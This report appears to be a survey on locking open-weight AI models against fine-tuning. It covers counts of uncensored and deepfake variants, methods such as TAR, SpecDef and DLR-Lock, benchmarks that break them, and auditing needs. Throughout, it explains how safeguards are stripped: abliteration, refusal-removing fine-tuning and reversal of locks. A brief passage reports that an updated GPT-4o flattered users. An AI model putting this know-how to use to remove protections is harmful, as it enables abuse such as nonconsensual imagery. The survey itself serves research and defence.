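# Governing the release of AI models that are built to resist modification

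## Open model weights and the case for locking them

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download them, run the model on their own computer and change it. This is now a common way to release AI. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open language models (models that read and write text) between November 2023 and March 2026. Most changes people make to such models are harmless, but some remove a model's safeguards or train it for abuse.

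One proposed answer is a model lock, a change the developer makes before publishing that leaves the model's outputs nearly the same but makes any further training much harder or more expensive. A tamper-resistant safeguard is narrower. It is trained or built into the weights so that one safety property, such as declining to help with weapons, survives attempts to change the model. Developers can apply either technique to an unsafe model, which creates the governance problem.

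### Weights, gradients and fine-tuning

A simple model could predict how many minutes a potato needs in the oven by multiplying the potato's mass in grams by a single weight, initially 0.3. Calculating an output from an input in this way is called a forward pass. For a 200-gram potato, the model predicts 200 × 0.3 = 60 minutes. If the potato actually took 70 minutes, the is prediction was off by 10. A common measure of error is the square of this difference, here 10 × 10 = 100. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. Here it is 2 × (60 − 70) × 200 = −4,000, and the minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the error. The training program multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.000005, the weight rises from 0.3 to 0.32, the prediction rises to 64 minutes,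 and the squared error falls to 36. The program repeats this process for many potatoes.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from a weight that somebody else has already found. A cook with a cooler oven can start at 0.32 and correct it with a handful of potatoes. Finding good values for the billions of weights in a large model takes a great deal of computing, but adapting them afterwards takes much less because, as with the cook, most of the work has already been done. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing further by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of extra ones, which users can share separately and load on top of the model. A lock is meant to spoil fine-tuning without changing the forward pass.

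### Why nobody can recall a published model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights and over 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot roll back. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it, and existing copies would keep working. Taking down the download page still helps somewhat because it slows the model's spread, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes.

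The safeguards that come with a published model are also easy to remove. Some are separate programs that screen the model's output. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, noted that users of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could remove its filter by deleting a few lines of code. Other safeguards are habits trained into the weights, mainly refusing certain requests, and fine-tuning can undo them. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to defeat even techniques meant to withstand tampering. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it for something else, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

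*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that none of this is unique to open weights. Researchers have stripped safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, using the same attack they used on the open model Llama-2. The objection is sound but incomplete. A company that hosts the fine-tuning, unlike a publisher of open weights, can watch for abuse, close an account and withdraw the altered model.

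### How many harmful variants there are

A variant is a model made by modifying another, and a harmful variant is one modified to do something dangerous or illegal. Counts of harmful variants differ widely because researchers count different things.

The usual starting point on deepfakes (realistic synthetic images of identifiable people) is *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). The researchers collected every model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, up to December 2024. There were 34,439, with almost 15 million downloads. The tag shows that a model reproduces somebody's likeness, but not that it was made for sexual images. Of these models, 14.5% were also tagged "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave such tags off. Among roughly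 2,000 deepfake models that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Making a deepfake model took as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. After the announcement, users joined an organised effort to archive the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that these users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, the main public site for open models.

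The broadest recent count of image models is in *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), which found 23,947 harmful entries on eight sites by 31 May 2026. The researchers searched with 99 keywords drawn from the sites' own rules, then had GPT-5 judge each model's advertised purpose from its description. Two experts checked a sample of 500 judgements and found 90% accurate. About three quarters of the entries advertised sexual content. The total needs careful interpretation because it counts each version and mirrored copy separately, and because "harmful" covers anything that at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts, including the infringement of intellectual property, which accounts for 38% of the entries. Only 935 entries reproduced real people, but this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 34,439, because a keyword search catches less than a tag does and Civitai's ban came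 between the two studies.

For six weeks in early 2026, Cui, Wu and Zhang followed a 4chan board where people ask for sexual images of real individuals and others make them (*From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026). Members had posted or pointed to 4,216 downloadable models. The publishers described 1,451 of these as sexually explicit, and 864 of the explicit ones were LoRA files, each trained on one person. The researchers also identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos on the board, 56% of which showed people who were not celebrities. Many of these people can be targeted without a model trained on them, because a general video model can animate a single photograph. To help in such cases, a lock would have to prevent the earlier modification that taught the general model to produce explicit material.

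For language models, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It again used a keyword search with results sorted by GPT-5, this time with no human check. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 unguarded models by tracing which models and training data each model descended from. That total includes base models that never had safeguards, one of them with 19 million downloads, so it measures the supply of unguarded models and is a poor guide to how many people remove safeguards. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that rely on uncensored models and classed a quarter as openly malicious.

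Makers published about 89 stripped originals a month until November 2025, when a free tool reduced the job to one command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month. The tool uses a method called abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppresses it without any training. By early 2026 it accounted for 54% of new originals. A lock that only obstructs gradients would not obviously prevent this kind of edit, so even locks that worked perfectly might solve only part of the problem.

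Deleting models after release has a poor record. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed language models that 10a Labs counted. One of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its files persist. Cui and colleagues found that nearly all the explicit models from the forum they studied were still available on a single archive site, although the original hosts had deleted 63% of the models there at least once. They advise concentrating on preventing publication. Locks move the intervention earlier still, to the developer of the base model.

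### Three reasons to want a lock

Safety researchers say they want to lock model weights to prevent misuse. Meta meant its Llama model for approved users only, but it leaked onto the public internet. Henderson and colleagues, writing after the leak, concluded that developers should expect weights to get out eventually and should make the weights themselves a last line of defence. They would count this defence as successful if it made the harmful use so expensive that an attacker would sooner train a new model from scratch.

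A developer may also want to protect its investment. Henderson and colleagues observe that many companies offer their models only as a hosted service, partly to keep trade secrets. A lock could offer a middle course, letting the public run the model without letting competitors build on it cheaply. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, describes the threat in similarly general terms, as users who fine-tune published weights for their own needs and perhaps redistribute the result.

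Avoiding liability is the least discussed motive for locking weights. When Henderson and colleagues were writing, one proposal for the European Union's AI Act would have subjected open-source models to liability, and they noted that this would push developers towards closed release. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, explicitly name the wish to "avoid liability". They associate it with what they call the safety regime, where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, and distinguish this from a security regime with determined attackers.

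These motives call for different protections. Someone worried about misuse wants a tamper-resistant safeguard that blocks weapons work, allows medical fine-tuning, and holds against a skilled opponent. Someone protecting an investment wants a lock on all fine-tuning, and breaking it need only cost a competitor more than the head start is worth. For liability, a much weaker barrier may be enough, provided it shows that the developer took reasonable steps. Whether a lock works therefore depends on which of these purposes it is meant to serve.

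### From self-destructing models to un-finetunable ones

Henderson and colleagues introduced the idea to the research literature in a paper posted in November 2022 and presented at a conference in August 2023. They used "self-destructing model" to mean one that resists adaptation to a chosen harmful task while remaining useful for others. Their training program repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model for the harmful task, and adjusted the starting weights so that the fine-tuning would work poorly. In a small demonstration, they largely prevented a modest-sized language model from being adapted to identify people's gender, without harming its ability to classify their professions.

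In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues extended the approach to large language models and introduced the term "tamper-resistant safeguards". *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filtered dangerous subjects out of the training data, so that a model never learns what an attacker would want to extract. By then the aim had widened from preventing harmful use to preventing unauthorized use. NeurIPS's *Lock-LLM Workshop* (2025), a full-day meeting held at the machine-learning conference on 6 December 2025, aimed, according to its title, to prevent "unauthorized knowledge use". It listed models that are un-finetunable, un-editable, un-compressible, un-usable and "un-distillate", meaning that nobody can train a second model to imitate them. Unauthorized use includes use by terrorists, but also by competitors and by researchers who did not ask permission.

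### Changing a model and examining it

A model can resist modification without resisting inspection, and vice versa, though the two are often confused. Anyone who downloads a locked open-weight model can still prompt it, read its weights and record its activations during a forward pass. Customers could pay to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, but never saw its weights.

Inspection means any examination of a model by someone other than its maker, and it overlaps with modification because some examinations consist of retraining the model. The UK AI Security Institute regards testing a model under hostile fine-tuning as a crucial step in any open release, because questioning a model alone cannot show what it would do after someone had altered it. A developer can run that test before locking the model, but an outsider who receives only the locked version will find the test much harder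 to run.

Locking a model's weights has the same effect whoever does it. The developer of an image model that will not undress real people can lock it, but so can the maker of a model trained to undress them. Locking the second model hinders anyone trying to retrain it into something harmless or to find out by fine-tuning what else it has learned. Makers of such models already protect their work by cruder means. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had planted 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases in the descriptions of 12 models, partly to trace unauthorised copies and partly so that strictly moderated sites might delete those copies. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes the dilemma of open weights as one of steering, because the interventions that let well-meaning operators push a model towards safer behaviour also let malicious users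 push it the other way. Locking prevents both groups from using those interventions, so the model stays as its maker left it.

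## How model locks work and how well they hold

No published method reliably stops a skilled, well-funded attacker from retraining an open-weight model. Several methods make retraining slower or more expensive, which may be enough to stop a careless user.

Model locks are either selective safeguards, which block one harmful skill, or general locks, which resist all fine-tuning. A developer who uses a general lock doesn't have to guess what attackers will want, but the lock also makes fine-tuning harder for every legitimate user, including auditors.

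### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known selective safeguard, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Like the self-destructing models of Henderson and colleagues, it simulates attacks during training. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which may be easy to remove. To protect against misuse in biology, the training program then repeats the following cycle 750 times:

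1. It copies the model and plays the attacker, fine-tuning the copy for 64 steps.
2. It measures how much dangerous ability the attacked copy has recovered.
3. It calculates which change to the original weights would have left the attacked copy less able.
4. It measures, on harmless text, how far the original has drifted from its normal behaviour, and calculates which change would correct the drift.
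5. It adds the two changes together in fixed proportions and applies them to the original.

In symbols, the program looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

L_TR is the measure from step 2, E is its average over the simulated attacks, and L_retain is the measure from step 4. The two λ values set the proportions, which were 4 to 1 for biology. An exact calculation in step 3 would have to trace the effect of each weight through all 64 steps of the attack. The program instead calculates the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it to the original, as though the attack had added a fixed amount to each weight.

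The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got their better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that an attacked copy spreads its guesses about the next word as evenly as it can. When they tried the obvious choice of maximizing the attacker's error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell back to a low level.

TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work without asking about weapons directly, and random guessing scores 25%. On biology, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1%, and averaged 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks. A model protected by a rival method, RMU, rose from 31.2% to 64.9% under the same attacks. TAR did less well at preserving refusals. After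 fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the standard model.

Using TAR to restrict knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects, by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was still the strongest result of its time, and it persuaded many researchers that the problem was tractable. It has since held up poorly when other groups tested it with attacks that its developers did not choose.

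### Blocking the gradient from harmful examples

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) insert a gate after the model's last main layer. Information passes forward through the gate as usual, but the gradient from a harmful training example cannot pass back, so that example does not change the weights before the gate.

The gate distinguishes harmful examples by their hidden state, the list of numbers the model has computed by that point. Suppose that a hidden state has only three numbers, and that the third is zero for every harmful example the developer has collected. The developer can then build a fixed matrix W that keeps the third number and deletes the other two. For a harmful example with hidden state h = (3, 4, 0), the product hW is (0, 0, 0). For a harmless one with h = (3, 0, 4), it is (0, 0, 4). The gate divides the length of hW by the length of h:

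r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖.

The ratio is 0 for the harmful example and 4/5 = 0.8 for the harmless one. The gate blocks the gradient when the ratio is at or below a threshold that the developer sets before release.

The design is based on a layer that multiplies h by the number hWhᵀ, which is 16 for the harmless example. Every term in this layer's gradient contains hW or its mirror image, so the gradient vanishes when hW is zero. A further layer divides by the same number, so the model's outputs stay the same. This division would be impossible if hW were exactly zero, so Huang and colleagues use directions in which harmful examples are nearly zero and rely on the threshold for the blocking.

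In tests of the gate, the attacker fine-tuned the last five layers on about 100 harmful examples. For Llama-3.1-8B and one dataset of harmful requests, this raised the attack success rate from 1% to 74% without the gate, but the rate stayed at 1% with it. The gate also kept the rate unchanged in the other five combinations of model and dataset.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because, for two of the three datasets, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that the developer had used to build the gate. The developer had set the threshold high enough to block all of them, so no gradient got through and the model could not change. On the third dataset, BeaverTails, a threshold that blocked every harmful example also blocked 21% of safe examples for one model and 31% for the other. Harmful examples unlike those in the developer's collection can get past the gate, and Huang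 and colleagues found that large enough updates from such examples can breach it. Collecting more examples is not a simple fix, because as the collection grows, fewer directions remain in which all the examples are close to zero.

The design also assumes that nobody can remove the gate. Huang and colleagues exclude attacks that delete, bypass or replace it. They describe a "partially protected" release, in which most weights are open but the provider keeps a small part fixed, perhaps by encrypting it or fusing it with neighbouring computations. An ordinary set of downloaded weights has no such protection, so for now the gate itself still needs to be secured against tampering.

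### SpecDef: making small steps necessary

Rosati and colleagues take the general approach. Their lock, SpecDef (spectral deformation), works by increasing curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change.

The one-weight model of potato cooking times shows why greater curvature requires smaller training steps. For a 200-gram potato that needs 70 minutes, the model's squared error is (200w − 70)², which has a curvature of 2 × 200² = 80,000. Starting from w = 0.3, a learning rate of 0.000005 reduced the error from 10 minutes to 6. A rate of 0.00003 would move the weight to 0.42 and the prediction to 84 minutes, which is 14 minutes too long. The next step would move the prediction to 50.4 minutes, which is 19.6 minutes too short, and the error would keep growing. For a simple error curve like this one, the error grows with each step when the learning rate exceeds 2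 divided by the curvature, which is 0.000025 here.

A model with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest, L, limits the learning rate for all of them. With a rate of 1/L, gradient descent is guaranteed to reach a point where the gradient is no larger than ε once the number of steps k satisfies

k ≥ (L‖θ₀ − θ\*‖)² / ε².

θ₀ is the starting set of weights, θ\* is the set training would settle on, and ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖ is the distance between them. If L is 10, the distance is 1 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 10,000 steps. Raising L to 100 gives a million. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a high number does not prove that every fine-tuning attempt will be slow. On a well-behaved problem, the best method of this type takes a number of steps that grows only with the square root of L.

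Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow an attacker. One is to increase the distance ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖, but a pretrained model already starts close to the weights that most fine-tuning would reach. The other is to leave the model at a bad point that training cannot escape, but such points are rare and finding one is computationally intractable. The remaining option is to change L.

SpecDef raises L without changing the model's outputs. Suppose that one layer of a model multiplies its input by a two-by-two matrix. SpecDef makes one entry 1,000 times larger and adds a second matrix that compensates:

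```
Original        Rescaled         Compensating
[ 2   0 ]       [ 2000   0 ]     [ 0.001   0 ]
[ 0   1 ]       [    0   1 ]     [ 0       1 ]
```

For the input (3, 4), the original matrix gives (2 × 3, 1 × 4) = (6, 4). The rescaled matrix gives (6000, 4), and the compensating matrix turns this back into (6, 4), so a user who only runs the model sees no difference.

Suppose someone fine-tunes the two nonzero numbers in the original matrix, using squared error. The curvature is 2 × 3² = 18 for the first number and 2 × 4² = 32 for the second, so L is 32. With a learning rate of 1/32, a single step removes more than half of the error in each output. In the compensating matrix, the first number has a curvature of 2 × 6000² = 72 million, while the second still has 32. The learning rate must fall to about 0.000000014 to keep the first number stable. At that rate, halving the second number's error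 takes about 1.6 million steps. Many language models stop learning at rates below 0.000001, according to Rosati and colleagues, because the updates become too small to have any numerical effect.

Real weight matrices are larger and rarely so tidy, but each has a set of singular values, the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. In most of their tests, Rosati and colleagues multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers. This requires no training run, and applying SpecDef to ten layers of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds. Even a multiplier of one billion changed Llama's scores on standard benchmarks by no more than about one point.

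Researchers tested the lock by trying to restore biological knowledge to models from which developers had removed it. They fine-tuned each model at five learning rates and counted the steps it took to score 60% on the WMDP biology questions. The results at the two highest rates follow, including those for ELM and RMU, which remove knowledge but make little or no attempt to prevent relearning.

| Protection | Score before the attack | Steps to 60%, learning rate 0.00001 | Steps to 60%, learning rate 0.00003 |
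|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data (*Deep Ignorance*) | 41% | Not reached in 510 | 126 |
| ELM with SpecDef, multiplier 10,000 | 20% | Model collapsed at 10 | Model collapsed at 10 |

All the earlier methods eventually failed. TAR lasted 66 steps, although its developers had reported resistance to hundreds. The SpecDef model did not reach the target at any of the five rates. It broke down instead, which Rosati and colleagues count as a success because a ruined model is useless to an attacker. Three optimisers designed to handle high curvature did not get around the lock at high multipliers.

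A multiplier that is too low can make fine-tuning faster. On gpt-oss-20b, a multiplier of 1,000 failed to prevent fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate tested. The runs ended after an average of 16 steps with an average score above the target, whereas the unlocked model had needed 580 steps. A modest increase in curvature makes the gradients larger, which speeds up training if it stays stable.

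The same paper also contains a proof that SpecDef cannot be secure, because an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training using resources that grow linearly with the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of locks that work by slowing convergence, because under standard assumptions only the weight matrices can increase curvature without limit. Choosing a bigger multiplier does not prevent the attack, since in theory the resources required grow only with the logarithm of the multiplier.

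Rosati and colleagues measured the computing resources needed to reverse the lock on a small model with 360 million parameters, after applying SpecDef to all its layers. With a multiplier of 100,000, reversal required a model about 4 times the size of the locked one. This rose to about 6 times with a multiplier of one million and about 10 times with ten million. Even at ten million, each training step took only 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.3 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The same multiples would be a more serious expense for a large model. Rosati and colleagues had enough computing power to demonstrate the reversal on only one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They conclude that locks like theirs can prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money, but would not stop a state.

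### DLR-Lock: making training expensive

An attacker who knows how locks like SpecDef work can recognise the rescaling and undo it. Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple start from this weakness and adopt Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that a system must stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

Sakamoto and colleagues argue that trying to hide the lock better by training the model to resist training is self-defeating, because it relies on the process that the lock is meant to obstruct. They tried this on a small image-recognition network, with 29 settings for lock strength and three learning rates. No run produced weights that both kept the original outputs and had the high curvature they sought, although such weights exist.

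Their paper also gives the most careful definition of what a lock should achieve. Let C(f → p) be the cost, in hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time, of the cheapest way to bring the original model f to performance p on some task. Let C(g → p) be the same cost for the locked model g. The lock has a locking factor of κ if

C(g → p) ≥ κ · C(f → p)

for every task and every target. The locked model must also perform almost as well as the original before any fine-tuning. If adapting the original takes 10 GPU-hours and adapting the locked model takes 200, then κ can be no more than 20. The definition is demanding because it refers to the cheapest method that anyone could use, including the cost of searching for good settings. An experiment can only try the methods its designers thought of, so a cleverer attacker may find a lower ratio.

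DLR-Lock, short for deep low-rank residual locking, relies on the fact that training a model takes more memory than running it. Suppose the potato model has two weights in a row. The first multiplies the mass by 0.5 and the second multiplies the result by 0.6, so 200 grams becomes 100 and then 60 minutes. Somebody who only wants the prediction can discard the 100 once they have the 60. Somebody training the model has to keep it, because the gradient for the second weight is 2 × (60 − 70) × 100 = −2,000. Training a chain of 140 weights would require storing about 140 such values for each potato.

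A language model is built from repeated blocks, each with a feed-forward part that processes one word or word fragment at a time. DLR-Lock replaces each feed-forward part with a chain of up to about 140 very thin layers, keeping the total number of weights roughly the same. The developer first trains each chain to imitate the part it replaces, then trains all the chains together to make the whole model's predictions match the original's. Running the locked model takes about as much arithmetic as running the original, but training it requires storing values from every layer of every chain.

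Thinner layers make training take more memory and time. If the model represents each word with d numbers, and each thin layer squeezes them through a bottleneck of r numbers, the layer has about 2dr weights, so halving r allows twice as many layers for the same total number of weights. Each layer has to store a multiple of d values during training, so the memory required grows in proportion to d/r. A GPU with limited memory can then process fewer words at once and takes longer to get through the same data. On this basis, Sakamoto and colleagues prove that κ grows at least in proportion to d/r. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model they built, d was 2,048 and r was 64, giving a ratio of 32.

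The proof applies only to an attacker who stores every intermediate value. This is a large gap, because a standard memory-saving technique recalculates these values when needed and, in its simplest form, adds only a third to the arithmetic. The d/r rule therefore describes how the lock scales against a naive user, while the evidence that it works against anyone more capable comes from experiments.

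In the main experiment, Sakamoto and colleagues locked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text using the memory-saving technique. The locked model never got as good as the unlocked one. The unlocked model matched the locked model's best result with 4.8 times less data, and counting the locked model's extra third of arithmetic raises the ratio to 6.4. Measured in GPU time, the ratio was 109, but this includes inefficiencies that better software could remove. The researchers treat 6.4 and 109 as lower and upper limits for this comparison. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the limits were 13.3 and 189.

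Other tasks gave lower ratios. On BeaverTails, the collection of harmful answers, fine-tuning three locked models to their best result took 17 to 39 times as long as fine-tuning the unlocked ones. On the simple task of deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, the locked and unlocked models needed almost the same number of training steps, but the largest locked model took 14.7 times as long, entirely because each step was slower. Since κ has to hold for every task, these lower figures are a better guide to it than the ratio of 189.

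Sakamoto and colleagues locked the same model with chains of different lengths, from a single layer to 142. Longer chains made training slower, as expected, but after fine-tuning, all the versions got stuck at about the same level of error, above that of the unlocked model. Chain length therefore does not explain the higher error, which the researchers attribute to the mismatch between the new layers and the rest of the model.

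DLR-Lock also damages the model more than SpecDef does. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, dropped from 73.0% to 58.1%. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the drop to a short training budget and their lack of access to Alibaba's training data. Models they trained from scratch lost at most 2.9 points on any benchmark, though those models were too weak for their MMLU scores to mean much. The locked Qwen3-8B also took 1.22 times as long to read prompts of about 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and 2.35 times as long to read prompts of about 1,000.

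An attacker can also convert the locked model back into an ordinary one. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this takes about as much computation as locking it did, and more if the attacker lacks suitable training data. For Qwen3-0.6B, locking took about 6.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. One Nvidia H100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed could do that much arithmetic in four to five hours, although the thin layers would make the real job slower. A large model would take far more computation to unlock, but only one person has to do it. That person can publish the unlocked copy, and everyone else can then fine-tune it with the usual amount of computation.

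### What broader tests found

Developers of safeguards generally choose which attacks to test them against. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that advantage in *TAMPERBENCH*. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five models with published defences built in. For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers then took the most harmful result in which the model kept at least 90% of its general ability, and scored its answers to dangerous requests from 0 (refusal or useless) to 1 (specific and convincing).

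All 21 models reached more than 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88, and the TAR version reached 0.76. But the TAR version had lost much of its general ability before any attack, scoring about 0.18 on a hard knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. In a smaller trial, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, so size gave no protection.

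Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. None withstood the full range of attacks while leaving the model useful, but some helped against weak attacks. When the attack used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, after the researchers had tuned its settings against that attack. Real users who accidentally include some bad examples in their training data are closer to this case than to a full-strength attack.

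TamperBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether TAR withholds knowledge, which was its original purpose. The relearning test by Rosati and colleagues does measure this, and TAR failed it too. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, noted that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but even the best defences last only several hundred when outsiders test them.

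One explanation is that many safeguards work mainly against the attacks their developers simulated. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four selective safeguards, mainly on models that generate or classify images. "Immunization" is another name for changing a model before release so that it resists harmful fine-tuning. The researchers first repeated the attack each safeguard's developers had anticipated, then varied the harmful data, the fine-tuning settings, or the form of the starting weights, one at a time.

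For image generators, researchers measured how closely a fine-tuned model could imitate a particular artist. If the original model scores 0.80 for similarity after fine-tuning and the immunized model scores 0.60, immunization has removed 25% of the ability. Against the attack that the developers expected, two of the safeguards, IMMA and CLAMP, removed a modest 18% to 40%, depending on the artist. When the attacker used a different learning rate, IMMA's figure for the painter Thomas Kinkade fell from 18.4% to 0.8%. The average for MIMA, a third method that protects several artists at once, fell from 20.8% to −5.3%, which means that the immunized model learned to imitate the artists better than the original did.

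Immunizing a model against several wordings of the image descriptions used in fine-tuning did not help much. Li and colleagues tried this with five wordings, and new wordings still cut the protection for Van Gogh's style from 20.0% to 6.5%. Safeguards are therefore unreliable, but they do not fail in every test. At the highest learning rate, CLAMP still removed 23.8% of the ability to imitate the artist Kelly McKernan, down from 37.2%.

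Neither group tested SpecDef or DLR-Lock. Almost all the evidence on those two comes from their developers, who in both cases tried to break their own method and reported what that required.

### Leaving the skill out

*Deep Ignorance* avoids the need for a lock by filtering the training data, so that the finished model has little dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover. TAR and similar safeguards are applied to a model that already has the knowledge, and are meant to suppress that knowledge in a way that fine-tuning cannot reverse.

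In the relearning test by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model took 126 steps to reach the target at the highest learning rate, about twice as many as TAR. The comparison is rough, because the filtered model was not a version of Llama and started from a higher score. The filtered model's apparent resistance at lower learning rates is weaker evidence, since even its unfiltered version hardly learns at those rates. The filtered model did eventually reach the target, so an attacker who has the missing material can still teach it to the model.

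Filtering does leave the rest of the model fully open to fine-tuning. A hospital can adapt a filtered model to its own records at the usual cost, and an outside examiner can retrain it to see what it can do. But the developer must decide what to leave out before the most expensive stage of training, whereas SpecDef takes seconds and works on a finished model. Filtering also suits specialised knowledge better than abilities built from ordinary material. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but an image model trained without pictures of faces or bodies would be of little use.

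## What inspectors need from a model and what a lock takes away

A locked model is hard to retrain, and retraining is sometimes the only way to find out what a model can do. In several experiments, a little fine-tuning revealed knowledge or harmful behavior that questioning the models had not.

### Five ways to inspect a model

Questioning needs the least access. The inspector sends prompts and studies the answers without seeing the model's inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, because the answers are concrete evidence about the system. But *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Since an inspector can never try them all, no number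 of harmless answers can prove that a model won't misbehave, although one harmful answer proves that it can. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than questioning.

With the weights, an inspector can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A common tool is the linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations to score, for example, how likely the model is to be deceiving the user. The inspector fits the probe on examples where the answer is already known. Fitting and using the probe require only forward passes through the model.

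Gradients help inspectors search more systematically for prompts that reveal a suspected behaviour. In training, gradients measure how the error changes with the weights, but the same calculation can show how the model's answer would change if the prompt were slightly different. An inspector can then adjust the prompt step by step until the behaviour appears.

Inspectors can also change the model. They can edit its weights, for example by using abliteration to suppress refusals, and then prompt the edited copy. Or they can fine-tune it on a few examples of a task and see whether its performance improves sharply. If it does, the model probably had most of the ability already.

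The table below compares these methods on four kinds of protected model, for an inspector who has no secret or decryption key. A model that works only with a secret performs poorly unless the prompt contains a password. Encrypted weights are unreadable without the key. Published studies test locks against attacks but not in audits, so most of the entries for locks are inferred from how the locks work.

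| Method | What it can find | General lock | Selective safeguard | Works only with a secret | Encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | Behaviour on the prompts tried | Works | Works | Shows only the behaviour without the secret | Works if the key holder runs the model |
| Reading activations | Signs of knowledge or deception missing from the answers | Works | Works | Works, but the hidden ability may be inactive | Fails |
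| Computing gradients | Prompts that bring out hidden behaviour | Works, but costs more with DLR-Lock | Works, unless a gate stops the gradient | Works, but may not find the secret | Fails |
| Editing weights | What the model does without its refusals | Works | Works, but the edited model may give false answers | Uncertain | Fails |
| Fine-tuning | Hidden abilities and tendencies | Much slower, or fails | Slower, or fails, on the protected subject | Often recovers the ability | Fails |

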